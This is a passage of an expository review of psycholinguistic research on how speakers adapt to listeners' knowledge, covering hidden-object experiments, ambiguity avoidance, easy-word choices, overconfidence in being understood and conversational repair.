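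Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, argues that experiments must also compare what speakers say when the objects stay the same and only the listener's view of the large triangle changes. If both people can see both triangles and the speaker says "small", she may have considered what they share, or she may just be describing what she sees, since everything in common ground is also in her own view. When the large triangle is hidden from the listener, a speaker who allows fully for her listener will treat it as if it were absent, while a fully egocentric speaker will treat it as if both of them could see it.

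### Hurried speakers and the monitoring account

Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, made this comparison with and without time pressure. According to the University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Audience design*, speakers with unlimited time said "the big triangle" only when the listener could also see the smaller one. Speakers under time pressure showed no sensitivity to what the listener could see. "Only" is probably too strong, because later researchers count this experiment among those in which speakers still regularly mentioned size when the other object was hidden from the listener.

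Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan an utterance from what they themselves know, without tailoring it to the listener, then check the plan against common ground and correct it if they can. On this monitoring-and-adjustment account, a hurried speaker uses information the listener lacks because she utters her first plan unchecked. The account also predicts that a description adjusted for the listener should take longer to plan, because the speaker has to check and correct it.

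The rival constraint-based account holds that speakers consider the listener's knowledge from the start, but as one of several influences that also include their own view. On this account, the speaker's own view has a stronger influence when the hidden object is hard to ignore, and speakers leak information about the object when their own view outweighs the other influences.

The effect of time pressure fits the monitoring account, but it doesn't rule out the rival account. What a speaker sees may come to mind faster than what she knows about her listener's view. A speaker in a hurry would then rely mostly on her own view, even if speakers don't normally form an egocentric plan and then correct it. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to look at what speakers do before they start talking.

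### How large the leak is

Vanlangendonck, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Common Ground in Audience Design*, ran a hidden-object experiment with 20 pairs of Dutch speakers, recording the speaker's descriptions and eye movements. The two players saw opposite sides of a grid with some closed compartments. They had practised with a real grid and looked at it from both sides. On each trial they viewed the objects for three seconds, and then a red circle showed the speaker which one to describe.

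In the simpler displays, the speaker saw two objects of the same kind, such as a large bottle and a small one, and the listener could see only the target, so mentioning size was unnecessary but harmless. In the harder displays, the speaker saw three sizes and had to describe the middle one, while the listener could see only that object and one of the others. "The medium bottle" fit the speaker's view but left the listener to guess between two bottles, so the speaker had to say "small" or "large", depending on which other bottle the listener could see.

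| Where the extra object was | Unneeded "small" or "large" (simpler displays) | "Medium" (harder displays) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (an unrelated object took its place) | 11% | at most 3% |
| Hidden from the listener | 18% | 9% |
| Visible to both | 99% | 99% |

The hidden object had a small but significant effect in both kinds of display. In the simpler displays, it raised the use of size words by about 7 percentage points, whereas an object that both players could see raised it by 88. The speakers thus behaved as if they relied on their own view about 8 per cent of the time and on the listener's the rest. In the harder displays, the corresponding figure was 7 to 9 per cent. The hidden object affected speakers' wording at nearly the same rate whether or not this could mislead the listener. If listeners guessed evenly between the two bottles when they heard "medium", they chose the wrong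 one in about one in twenty of the harder trials with a hidden object.

We can use these rates to work out how much a leak tells the listener. Suppose he can see one bottle, and thinks it equally likely that the speaker can see a second one and that she can't. She then says "the large bottle". Using the unrounded rates, the probability that she can see another bottle is:

0.184 / (0.184 + 0.113) = 0.62

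If he assumed she was fully egocentric, he would replace 0.184 with 0.989 and get 0.90, which is far too confident. If he assumed she allowed fully for his view, he would learn nothing from the word and stay at 0.5. A pragmatic learner faces the same choice when it interprets a remark that makes sense only given something it can't see. Here, assuming that speakers allow fully for the listener's view is much closer to the truth than assuming that they ignore it.

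The eye movements support an early role for common ground. While planning what to say in the simpler displays, speakers looked at the extra object an average of 0.87 times when the listener could also see it and 0.65 times when it was hidden from the listener. They looked at an unrelated object in the same place only 0.17 times. So speakers were already distinguishing shared objects from hidden ones, though they could not ignore the latter. They also took no longer to start speaking when an object was hidden, which is evidence against a slow correction for what the listener could see.

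The timing evidence is weaker than it looks because speakers had three seconds to study the grid before they learned which object was the target. Some reported using this time to look for objects that came in threes, so they may have largely worked out the listener's view before timing began. Vanlangendonck and colleagues also discarded trials with false starts, self-corrections or slow responses, where a speaker correcting an egocentric plan would be easiest to detect. Gann (2012), in *Toward a Comprehensive Theory of Audience Design*, found that speakers often corrected themselves mid-sentence to take in new common ground, and concluded that they had difficulty adjusting their perspective.

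The main result, that speakers mostly adapt to the listener but sometimes leak privileged information, is better supported. Vanlangendonck and colleagues largely replicated it in a later brain-imaging study, *Taking common ground into account*. Speakers adapted slightly less often in that study, perhaps because they kept switching between describing objects for a partner and describing them for no one. Nadig and Sedivy (2002) had already found that five- and six-year-olds mentioned size more often when the listener could see the contrasting object than when only the child could, so speakers start making some allowance for listeners early in life.

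### Speakers with something to hide

Speakers in these games lose little by leaking information about the hidden object, and they may not care whether they do. Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006), in *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, gave speakers a reason to care. Both players earned points when the listener identified the target, and the listener could earn more by guessing the hidden object. For half of the experiment, speakers had instructions to keep the hidden object's identity secret. They could do this by saying "the triangle", yet they mentioned size more often when trying to conceal the object than when they weren't.

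The usual explanation is that an instruction to conceal something draws attention to it. Wardlow Lane developed this idea in her dissertation, *Not saying what's on your mind*, which distinguishes internal pressures on the speaker, such as how prominent the hidden object is in her mind, from the external pressure to be understood. In experiments she published with Ferreira in 2008, speakers leaked more when the hidden object was more prominent, even though the leak could make the listener choose wrongly. Wardlow Lane and Liersch (2012), in *Can you keep a secret?*, found that speakers leaked most when they had both an instruction and a cash incentive to keep the secret. Sellers with an incentive to stay quiet gave away more even when the game was a sale, a more familiar setting for withholding information. In her dissertation, Wardlow Lane advises that the best way to avoid mentioning something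 is to avoid thinking about it.

In experiments by Kaland and colleagues, speakers were more likely to call a triangle "small" when the hidden figure was a large triangle than when it was a large square, as we would expect if a close match in shape makes the hidden figure more prominent. Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018), in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, repeated this design with 90 pairs and did not find the effect. Speakers mentioned the contrasting size or colour in 43 per cent of the trials with a close match and 40 per cent of the others. This result counts against the prominence explanation but does not test the concealment finding, because Damen and colleagues did not ask their speakers to keep a secret.

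Rates of around 40 per cent probably don't show far more leaking than the Dutch bottle experiment. In every trial the hidden figure differed from the target in size or colour, so there was no baseline to subtract. And 59 of the 90 speakers either mentioned size and colour every time or never used an adjective, so they were not responding to what was behind the barrier. Damen and colleagues suggest that the six colours in the game encouraged people to mention colour throughout.

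The experiment also tested whether reminding speakers of the listener's view helps. Before each description, some speakers were asked which figures their listener could see, and others which figures they could see themselves. Speakers who were asked neither question mentioned the contrast in 50 per cent of descriptions. Those asked about the listener's view mentioned it in 45 per cent, and those asked about their own view in 29 per cent, the reverse of what Damen and colleagues had predicted. None of these differences was statistically significant. But most speakers followed a fixed policy, so each group of 30 supplied not much more than 30 independent observations, and the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable effect.

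Speakers who reported considering their listener's perspective leaked less. However, they gave that rating after all 40 rounds, and a speaker who had never used an adjective may have inferred from her own descriptions that she had been considerate. Every pair identified all 40 targets correctly, so speakers had no practical reason to change how they described the targets.

### Names that only the speaker has learned

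Using a word the listener does not know is a more harmful kind of egocentrism. Wu and Keysar (2007) taught speakers names for 24 unfamiliar shapes. According to Gorman, Gegg-Harrison and colleagues in *Memory Representations Supporting Speakers' Choice of Referring Expression*, some listeners had learned 18 of the names together with the speaker, while others knew far fewer. The speaker knew how much her partner had learned and could either name a shape or describe what it looked like.

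Speakers who shared more names with their partner used names more, including some that the partner had never learned. Live Science reported in *Study: Familiarity Can Muddle Communication* that these partners asked for clarification twice as often as partners who shared fewer names. The speakers seem to have relied on a general sense of how much they had in common instead of tracking each name. This rule is reasonable when most names are shared. With 18 of 24 shared, a speaker who always used names would confuse her partner only a quarter of the time and would avoid many long descriptions. But the rule fails when she knows something that her partner doesn't, and she may not notice, since speakers tend to overestimate how well listeners understand them.

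Heller, Gorman and Tanenhaus (2012) dispute the conclusion that speakers lose track of what is shared. They looked at the form of the whole expression and found that speakers marked the difference between shared and privileged names quite effectively, although they sometimes included a privileged name in a longer expression. For example, if a shape called a "dapple" looks like a bent fork, "the dapple" works only for a listener who knows the name, while "the dapple, the one like a bent fork" also works for a listener who doesn't, and teaches him the name. A researcher who counts both as uses of a privileged name will fail to distinguish the considerate speaker from the egocentric one.

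Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, add that speakers often combine a name and a description when they are unsure whether the listener knows the name. When two people have learned some of the names together, speakers are good at using only the names their partner knows. They have more trouble when they have no shared experience to remember.

This suggests that much audience design depends on ordinary memory. Meeting a partner again may remind a speaker of the words he used with him before, without the speaker deliberately working out who knows what. If so, people with poorer memories should adapt less. The University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground*, another teaching page, describes an experiment in which Horton and Spieler (2007) tested this with younger and older adults. Younger speakers gave shorter descriptions to a partner with whom they had already discussed the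 pictures than to a new one. Older speakers showed no comparable adjustment.

### Allowing for what the listener might see

In all of these experiments, the speaker sees or knows more than the listener. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021) studied the opposite case, in which some compartments were closed to the speaker and open to the listener. For example, a speaker might see only one star in the grid and know that her listener can see into two compartments that she can't. "The star" identifies the target among the objects she can see, but there may be another star in one of those compartments. Hawkins and colleagues found that speakers allowed for this possibility, giving more informative descriptions when there were compartments they could not see into.

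A speaker in this position may say "the blue star" when there is only one star in the whole display. An observer would class "blue" as redundant, like the "small" used by the speaker with a hidden triangle. But she adds "blue" to allow for her listener's view, while the other speaker adds "small" because she fails to do so. A learner cannot distinguish these two cases from the redundant word alone.

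Hawkins and colleagues also propose a model that could reconcile the results on egocentrism. In it, taking another person's perspective is effortful, and speakers and listeners each choose how much effort to make, partly based on how much they expect from the other. Simulated speakers and listeners who balanced this effort against the risk of misunderstanding settled on giving the other's perspective intermediate weight. Occasional leaks are then worth tolerating to save effort, especially in a game where they rarely cause an error. Like the monitoring account, the model treats perspective-taking as effortful, but it does not assume that everyone starts from an egocentric plan.

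The same reasoning applies to experiments on listeners, many of which used an actor reading scripted instructions. Hawkins and colleagues compared such scripts with what real speakers said and found the scripts less informative than listeners would expect from someone who could not see everything. Some apparent failures by listeners may therefore have been reasonable trust in a speaker who gave too little information. Listeners made fewer errors as they learned what to expect from this speaker.

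Barr and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, also studied listeners. They examined how people interpret a phrase such as "the large candle" when they know that the speaker's view conflicts with theirs. Normally a listener who hears "large" can start looking for an object with a smaller counterpart before he hears "candle". According to the paper's title, a conflict of perspectives disrupts this inference. Human listeners, too, find it harder to work out why a speaker chose a word when they can't assume that she sees what they see.

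It therefore remains unclear whether speakers correct an egocentric plan or weigh several cues at once. Overall leak rates cannot settle the question, because a speaker who always starts from her own view and catches 92 per cent of her mistakes produces the same average as one who gives that view a weight of 8 per cent throughout. The difference would matter to a learner mainly when conditions change. If correction takes spare time and attention, a speaker model fitted to relaxed people will be wrong about people who are rushed. Horton and Keysar's result is a reason to expect this error whichever account is right.

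### From hidden triangles to private wishes

The speakers in Vanlangendonck and colleagues' experiment could have ignored every hidden object, because none was ever the target. People explaining what they want can't ignore their private knowledge, because it is what they are talking about. They have to use it while keeping track of how much the other person already knows. Wardlow Lane and Ferreira's game was slightly closer to this situation, because the speaker sometimes had to describe an object that only she could see.

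The barrier also makes the listener's ignorance unusually obvious, because the speaker can point to the one object the listener doesn't know about. A woman telling a letting agent what she wants in a flat has no comparable cue to what the agent doesn't know. If she has worked night shifts for ten years, it may not occur to her that the agent doesn't know she sleeps during the day.

She would also make the opposite mistake from an egocentric speaker in the triangle game, who says a word too many but whose listener usually finds the right object anyway. If she takes her need for daytime quiet to be obvious, she says too little, and the agent has no extra word from which to guess it. The experiments with names are closer to her case, because a speaker who uses a name that her partner never learned leaves out the description he needs. But he knows that he hasn't understood and can ask, while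 an agent who has never heard about the night shifts has no reason to ask.

In nearly all of these experiments, the experimenter also chooses what the speaker has to talk about. Do, Papafragou and Trueswell (2020) point out that the ample evidence of audience design concerns how speakers adapt the form of an utterance once they have decided that something is worth mentioning, not whether they mention it at all. Keysar cites an experiment by Brown and Dell (1987) in which people retold short stories, such as one about a stabbing. They mentioned the weapon more often if it was unusual, for example an ice pick instead of a knife. They did so just as much when the listener already knew what the weapon was, which suggests that they weren't doing it to keep the listener from imagining a knife. Speakers may choose what to mention based on what strikes them as unusual, even if they word it carefully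 for their audience.

Experiments with richer kinds of knowledge suggest that speakers can, to some extent, fit their wording to what a listener knows. Isaacs and Clark (1987) found that New Yorkers described the city's landmarks differently to a fellow New Yorker than to a stranger. In *Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge* (2015), people described film characters to a partner without being sure which films the partner knew. They gave more information, particularly about appearance, when the partner probably wouldn't recognise the character. Speakers who did better on a test of understanding other minds increased the detail more. But the speakers' own knowledge also shaped their descriptions, as it did in the hidden-object games.

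The speaker's goal may also matter. Damen and colleagues cite an experiment by Yoon, Koh and Brown-Schmidt (2012) in which speakers adapted better to the listener's view when making requests than when giving information. This is mildly encouraging for a machine that learns from requests. Damen and colleagues also cite Horton and Gerrig (2002), whose speakers learned over repeated rounds to say what their listeners needed. These speakers improved because the listeners told them when a description fell short, which a listener can only do if he knows something is missing.

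## Experiments on ambiguous and incomplete messages

Speakers rarely say too little when every alternative is in plain view. In the Dutch bottle experiment, they almost always mentioned size if the listener could also see the second bottle. In a German experiment, 49 pairs of people discussed objects in displays of six, where each target had a counterpart of the same kind in another colour or pattern. Speakers left out the distinguishing detail in only 2.1 per cent of trials, and in 39 per cent they added a detail the listener didn't need.

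The German speakers had three seconds to look at the display before they learned which object was the target, and a bell or buzzer after each trial signaled whether the listener had identified it correctly. Speakers underspecify more often when they have to notice on their own that a message is ambiguous or incomplete. This can happen even with pictures, as it did in Davies and Kreysa's experiments when speakers never looked directly at the second object.

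A speaker may leave out a detail because she didn't notice that the listener needed it, thought he would know it anyway, or found it too much effort to say. Her message is the same in all three cases, so experimenters have to change something about her situation to find out why she left the detail out.

### Two objects with one name

Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005), in *How do speakers avoid ambiguous linguistic expressions?*, ran three experiments in which speakers described objects such as a bat (the animal). Some displays also contained a larger bat of the same kind, and others contained a baseball bat, so "the bat" was ambiguous in both. Speakers almost always said enough to distinguish the two animals, but only sometimes enough to distinguish the animal from the baseball bat.

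A speaker can see that two animals are alike before she chooses any words. To notice that "bat" could also refer to the baseball bat, she has to think of the baseball bat's name, even though she isn't trying to name it. Speakers did no better at avoiding this ambiguity when they knew they would have to describe the other object next. But once they had called one object a "bat", they consistently avoided using the same word for the other, so they could detect the ambiguity, but reliably only after saying the word.

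Eye movements support the same conclusion. *Do bilinguals avoid ambiguity?*, by Liu, Sorace and Smith, describes an experiment in which Rabagliati and Robertson (2017) gave people about four seconds to study three pictures before asking them to name one. Adults again tended to say just "bat". They looked back and forth between the two bats more than between unrelated pictures, but only after they had spoken.

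Some linguists think that bilinguals would rather be redundant than ambiguous, so Liu and Sorace had reason to expect bilinguals to be more careful. With Smith, they tested 24 Mandarin speakers living in Britain and 23 in China on Mandarin words that sound or look alike, and found no reliable difference between the groups. This was a weak test of the idea, because it asked for a single word, which discouraged people from elaborating. In an eye-tracking follow-up, bilinguals were, if anything, more likely to use ambiguous words.

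People describing what they want can make the same mistake. An American in London who asks for a flat on the first floor probably means one at street level, but the letting agent will look for one up a flight of stairs. The American can't tell from her surroundings that the phrase has a second meaning.

### Small words that prevent a misreading

Some ambiguities last only a moment. Someone who hears "The coach knew you missed practice" may think, on reaching "you", that the coach knew them personally. Adding "that" after "knew" prevents this misreading. The misreading doesn't arise with "I" in place of "you", because "I" can't be the object of "knew". If speakers add "that" to help their listeners, they should add it more often before "you" than before "I".

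Ferreira and Dell (2000), in *Effect of ambiguity and lexical availability on syntactic and lexical production*, tested whether speakers add "that" to prevent a misreading. In six experiments, people said sentences from memory, and they were no more likely to include "that" where it would prevent a misreading. Their choice depended instead on how easily the next word came to mind. They left out "that" more often when the next word was one they had just used.

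Speakers have little time to consider how a sentence might sound while they are saying it, so Ferreira (2006), in *Avoid Ambiguity! (If You Can)*, removed the time pressure and asked people outright to be clear. Forty people rewrote 24 sentences such as "The team defeated in the Super Bowl vowed revenge the next season". They could include or leave out words such as "that was" before "defeated", whichever made the sentence easier to understand. Without those words, a reader may at first think the team won. Replacing "defeated" with "beaten" rules out that misreading.

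In a separate test, another 40 people completed fragments such as "The team defeated...". They treated the team as the winner 63 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for fragments with words like "beaten", so the ambiguity was real. The writers included the helpful words in 59.0 per cent of the ambiguous sentences and 55.3 per cent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Ferreira repeated the comparison with 48 new people, the figures were 61.1 and 60.7 per cent. The margin of error in that experiment makes a true difference of more than about five percentage points unlikely.

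The writers may have paid a little attention to what was plausible. They included the words in 63.2 per cent of sentences whose subject was likely to perform the action, such as a winning team with the verb "defeated", and in 58.5 per cent of those whose subject was unlikely to, such as a losing team. The difference was marginally significant and came almost entirely from sentences with unambiguous verbs, where there was no misreading to prevent, so it is weak evidence that the writers were avoiding ambiguity.

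In some other experiments, speakers took more care to avoid ambiguity. Haywood, Pickering and Branigan (2005), in *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?*, had two people take turns telling each other how to move objects around a grid. An instruction such as "put the penguin in the cup on the plate" can mean that the penguin is already in the cup or that it should go there. Speakers were more likely to say "the penguin that's in the cup" when the grid allowed both readings. Taking turns may have reminded them how confusing such instructions are to follow. But Kraljic and Brennan (2005) found no such effect with similar instructions. Ferreira (2008), in *Ambiguity, Accessibility, and a Division of Labor for Communicative Success*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that speakers rarely avoid ambiguous sentences and seem to choose what is easy to say.

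Most of this evidence comes from sentences that become clear by the end, so the listener is briefly delayed but still gets the message. A speaker might reasonably not bother to prevent that. Ferrell and Rohde's *Seeing the moose with binoculars* used sentences that stay ambiguous. Eighty people listened to a one-minute story with four or five such sentences, for example "Zainab saw the moose with binoculars". A cartoon showed them which meaning was right, and they then retold the story to someone who hadn't seen the cartoon. Nobody told them to be clear. They resolved the ambiguity in 73.9 per cent of 245 retellings of the ambiguous sentences.

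| Source of the ambiguity | Share resolved |
|---|---|
| Who "she" refers to | 80.3% |
| Who has the binoculars | 78.8% |
| Words with two meanings | 70.6% |
| Whether every hiker saw the same moose | 61.7% |

These speakers avoided ambiguity much more often than the older experiments would suggest, although they still left about a quarter of the sentences ambiguous. But the cartoon gave them help that speakers don't usually have. Someone who has just seen a moose holding binoculars is likely to say so because it is strange, whether or not she has noticed that the original sentence is ambiguous. To measure the effect of the ambiguity itself, we would need to know how often people choose the explicit wording when the original sentence is clear. The figure for words with two meanings is also uncertain. Ferrell and Rohde report odds of 0.62 that speakers avoided this kind of ambiguity, which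 would mean that they usually didn't, and this is hard to reconcile with the 70.6 per cent.

### Easy words in place of accurate ones

A speaker who knows exactly what she means may still choose a word that fits her meaning badly because a better one is slower to come to mind. This is hard to show with ordinary words. If someone calls a kitten a cat, she may have settled for the easier word, or she may not have been thinking about its age.

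Koranda, Zettersten and MacDonald (2022), in *Good-Enough Production*, solved this problem by inventing a tiny language in which they knew exactly how well each word fitted. Across four experiments, 181 students learned eight made-up words, such as "grah" and "pim", for eight compass directions spaced 45 degrees apart. Four words came up four times as often as the others during training. The students then played a game in which they saw an arrow and typed a word to send a group of elves towards buried treasure. Many arrows pointed between the direction for a common word and the direction for a rare one. Students earned more points the closer their word's direction was to the arrow's.

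In all four experiments, players favoured common words over rare ones, as if the common words were between 3.1 and 7.2 degrees closer to the arrow than they really were. This lowered their scores. For example, if an arrow is 20 degrees from a rare word and 25 degrees from a common one, the rare word earns 25 points and the common one 20, before any adjustment for speed. In the first two experiments, faster typing also raised the score, but typing 300 milliseconds faster changed it by only about 4 per cent, so a player would have to type the common word nearly two seconds faster to make up the difference.

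Most players could still recall the rare words at the end, and in three of the experiments, players who recalled all eight words still preferred the common ones. This suggests that forgetting does not fully explain the preference. The fourth experiment separated practice with a word from familiarity with the direction it names. It also found the preference, but the effect was not significant among the 33 players with perfect recall, so forgetting may explain part of that result.

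*Accessibility factors that lead to good-enough language production* (2022) extends the finding to real words. People labelled pictures of insects and musical instruments, with an incentive to use specific names such as "bee" instead of "insect". They used the specific name more often when it was common, when they had recently encountered it, and when they had no time limit.

Choosing an easier word can still be cooperative. Koranda and colleagues cite simulations by Piantadosi and colleagues (2012) in which vague common words make communication more efficient overall than precise rare ones. A listener can often work out the specific meaning from the situation, but he will misunderstand the speaker if he assumes she chose the vague word deliberately. A pragmatic learner that hears "insect" from someone who could have said "bee" will lower its estimate that she meant a bee, when she may only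 have been in a hurry. Someone who asks for a "quiet" flat may mean one without a shared bedroom wall, and have said "quiet" only because it was the first word that came to her.

### Whether speakers know that they have failed

Speakers could make up for these lapses if they realised when a message had failed. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested whether they do. They gave each speaker an ambiguous sentence, like "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", and a particular meaning to convey to a listener. Speakers then estimated whether the listener had understood, and they consistently overestimated how often they had succeeded.

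In the University of Chicago Chronicle, Keysar said that even speakers who had been warned still thought their intonation had conveyed the meaning. He compared this with the illusion of control people have when they choose their own lottery numbers. Speakers overestimated more often when the ambiguity lay in the structure of the sentence than when it lay in a single word. Henly's explanation was that, with an ambiguous word, speakers could see that intonation would not show which meaning they intended.

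Keysar and Henly also tested people who overheard the speaker and knew the intended meaning, and these people did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker would be understood. The speakers' overestimates therefore can't be explained just by the difficulty of imagining how a sentence sounds to someone who doesn't know what it means. Fay, Page and Serfaty (2010), in *Listeners influence speakers’ perceived communication effectiveness*, again found that speakers overestimated when they read their sentences with a listener present, but not when they read them with no listener there.

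Kruger and colleagues (2005) found that people also overestimate how clear their emails are, so a listener doesn't have to be present for this error to occur. The recipients overestimated how well they had understood the messages, too. They didn't know what the sender had meant, so the sender's private knowledge can't explain their mistake. Psychologists have probably used one name, the illusion of understanding, for several errors with different causes.

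In the best-known demonstration, which doesn't involve speech, Newton (1990) asked some people to tap the rhythms of familiar songs from a list of 25 and others to guess the songs. The listeners rarely could, but the tappers greatly overestimated how many they would identify. A tapper presumably hears the tune in her head, while the listener hears only knocks on a table. The experiment is part of an unpublished dissertation, which most readers know through a summary by Griffin and Ross (1991). Because tapping removes almost everything that would identify a song, we can infer little from the size of the error about people who can use words.

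Knowing the listener well can make the illusion worse. Savitsky and colleagues (2011) found that speakers overestimate their success more with people close to them than with strangers, and called this the closeness-communication bias. They quote a woman who forgets the English names of her spices while cooking with her husband and expects him to know which one she wants. A friend or husband may well understand more than a stranger would, but the difference is smaller than the speaker expects.

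The illusion persists even when listeners have almost no information about what the speaker means. Lau and colleagues (2022) found it when speakers and listeners had no language in common. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) reports that Italians overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more when they heard Spanish than when they heard a Chinese dialect, while Mandarin speakers showed the opposite pattern. In both groups, familiar sounds made listeners more confident.

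This evidence shows that a speaker's confidence is a poor sign that her message was complete. We can't use it to estimate how often speakers make this mistake in ordinary conversation, because Keysar and Henly chose sentences that would mislead many listeners and had speakers say them as written. A speaker who was free to say "The woman he was chasing was on a bicycle" would have had less reason to be wrong about whether she was understood.

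### Three reasons for a missing detail

The RSA speaker rule can represent each of the three reasons. Suppose a speaker can say "the bat" or "the baseball bat", and a listener who hears "the bat" would in fact think the two objects equally likely. The following table shows the probability that the speaker says "the bat" when α is 4, depending on how likely she thinks the listener is to choose correctly after hearing it and how much effort the extra word takes.

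| Speaker | Her estimate of the listener's success with "the bat" | Cost of the extra word | Chance that she says "the bat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the ambiguity and finds the word easy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 15% |
| Doesn't notice the second meaning | 1 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Thinks her meaning is obvious | 0.9 | 0.25 | 64% |
| Sees the ambiguity but finds the word hard | 0.5 | 1 | 77% |

The last three speakers omit the word at similar rates, so counting omissions would not distinguish them, but different kinds of help would work for each. The speaker who didn't notice the second meaning needs someone to point it out. The one who thought her meaning was obvious needs to learn what the listener doesn't know. The one who found the word hard needs more time or a better reason to make the effort.

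Pointing out the ambiguity does change what speakers do, as two experiments on intonation described by Ferreira show. Allbritton, McKoon and Ratcliff (1996) had people read ambiguous sentences aloud, and they used intonation that made the meaning clear only when the experimenters had told them about the ambiguity. Snedeker and Trueswell (2003) had speakers give instructions such as "tap the frog with the flower", where the flower may be the tool or something the frog is holding. These speakers also used helpful intonation only if they were aware of both meanings. Speakers in both experiments were able and willing to make the distinction, so those who didn't make it probably hadn't noticed the ambiguity. The same explanation fits Ferreira's writers, who had to copy out each sentence anyway and could have added two more words with little trouble.

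The speakers Keysar and Henly warned, by contrast, presumably knew that the sentence had two meanings and still expected the listener to get the right one. The greater overestimates among friends also suggest that people assume too much about what the listener knows, since there is no obvious reason why a speaker would be worse at noticing a second meaning when talking to a friend.

The best evidence that effort affects word choice comes from the compass game and the insect pictures. In both, people knew the more accurate word and had a reason to use it, but how often they used it depended on how common the word was or how much time they had. Another test would be to raise the reward for precision and see whether people stop settling for easier words. *When precision pays* describes an experiment of this kind with the compass task.

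Such a test would not always separate effort from failure to notice, because looking for a second meaning also takes effort. *Reference frame selection in dialog* describes this difficulty in a task where people told each other where objects were. "Left of the chair" can mean left as the speaker sees it or left for someone sitting in the chair. Some groups adapted to each other's way of speaking, and others didn't at all. They may not have noticed that the phrase had two meanings, or they may not have been motivated to solve the task. A speaker offered more money for accuracy might look harder for ambiguities and also choose her words more carefully. To isolate effort, an experimenter would have to point out the ambiguity to everyone and vary only the reward.

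The reason for an omission determines what a listener can learn from it. If a speaker leaves out a detail because it isn't worth the effort of saying, her silence is some evidence that it matters little to her. If she didn't notice that the detail was needed, or thought it obvious, it may matter to her as much as anything she did say. The RSA speaker rule already accounts for the first case through the cost of an utterance, although a modeller who sets that cost by counting words will miss the difference between common and rare words.

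### Messages chosen by the experimenter

As in the hidden-object games, the speaker in almost all of these experiments gets her message from someone else. An error rate from the bat or compass experiments therefore does not measure how often people forget a wish of their own, such as wanting somewhere to keep a bicycle.

Chang and colleagues (2010) came closer to measuring this when they studied hospital interns handing over their patients at the end of a shift. The departing interns decided for themselves what to pass on. For 60 per cent of patients, the incoming intern did not identify the information the departing intern thought most important, although the interns rated the handovers highly. The departing interns could still say afterwards what had mattered most, so the study measured what failed to reach a colleague, including things said but not taken in, rather than what the departing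 intern had failed to think of.

To measure that, an experimenter would need evidence of what a person wants other than her own description. The person could, for instance, list what she wants in a flat and then choose between real flats, some of which lack things she didn't mention. If she rejects a flat that meets every item on her list, the list was incomplete. The experimenter could then ask whether she had forgotten the missing item, taken it for granted or thought it not worth saying.

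## Observations of everyday talk

People in ordinary conversation choose their own subjects and have their own reasons for talking, and their listeners can interrupt, ask questions or guess. Recordings capture all of this, and fieldworkers also reach communities far from the universities where most experimenters find their volunteers. But researchers can't be certain what the speaker meant, as they can in experiments where they mark the target themselves. They have to judge whether the speaker said enough from the conversation itself, usually from how the listener reacted.

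### References that two people build

In recorded conversations, speakers often identify what they mean in several steps, sometimes with the listener's help. In one example from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), a speaker says he is staying until Monday, the listener asks whether he means a week from tomorrow, and he says yes. In another, a speaker mentions a hole in the side of a tube, waits for a "yeah", and only then explains which hole. Some speakers knowingly begin with a phrase that can't identify anyone, such as "what's-his-name", and supply the name a moment later. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that psychologists had been treating speakers as if they were writing to distant readers, with nothing left to do after choosing an identifying phrase and saying it.

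To study this more systematically, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated eight pairs of Stanford students with a screen between the partners. Both partners had the same 12 tangrams, which are silhouettes made from seven simple shapes. One partner, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the matcher's figures the same way. They could talk as much as they liked, and they played six rounds with the same figures in new orders.

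| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures placed after one description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
| Figures for which the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |
| Figures for which the matcher suggested a detail to confirm | 37% | 2% |

One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". In the first round, the directors' opening descriptions were often not enough for the matcher to identify the figure, but the pairs eventually made mistakes in only 2 per cent of placements.

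Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this by a principle of least collaborative effort, under which speaker and listener try to minimize their combined work. Suppose an extra detail takes six words, and a listener who needs it can get it through a question and answer totaling ten words. If only half of listeners need it, leaving it out adds five words on average, so the shorter description saves effort even though it often fails. A speaker may also lack time to plan a full description, or may not know which description her listener would accept.

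Every matcher in the tangram game could reply, so the game alone can't show that these replies made the descriptions shorter. For evidence of this, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs rely on earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which people shortened their repeated descriptions less when they spoke into a tape recorder.

The figures also had no ready-made names. When Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tried the game with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" from the start. So we should expect the most negotiation over things that are hard to name. A price limit is easy to state, but someone who wants a flat with a certain atmosphere may need several attempts and some help from the listener to describe it.

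### How often listeners ask for help

Repair is the term for the questions and corrections people use to fix misunderstandings in conversation. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues measured how often listeners ask for repair. They filmed families and friends talking informally in 12 languages from eight language families, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

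Listeners asked for clarification in three main ways in every language studied. "Huh?" leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong, "Who?" shows which part the listener missed, and "She had a boy?" offers a guess for the speaker to confirm. Listeners tended to use the most specific form they could, although "Huh?" would have been less work for them. They used an open request such as "Huh?" in an estimated 39 per cent of cases in ordinary conditions, 78 per cent when there was noise, and 76 per cent when the listener was busy with something else.

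Together, the listener's question and the speaker's answer were about as long as the utterance they repaired. After "Huh?", the speaker normally repeats the whole utterance, but after a question such as "Who?", the speaker needs to supply only the missing part. Repair still takes fairly little effort on average, so it is reasonable for a speaker to try a short version first.

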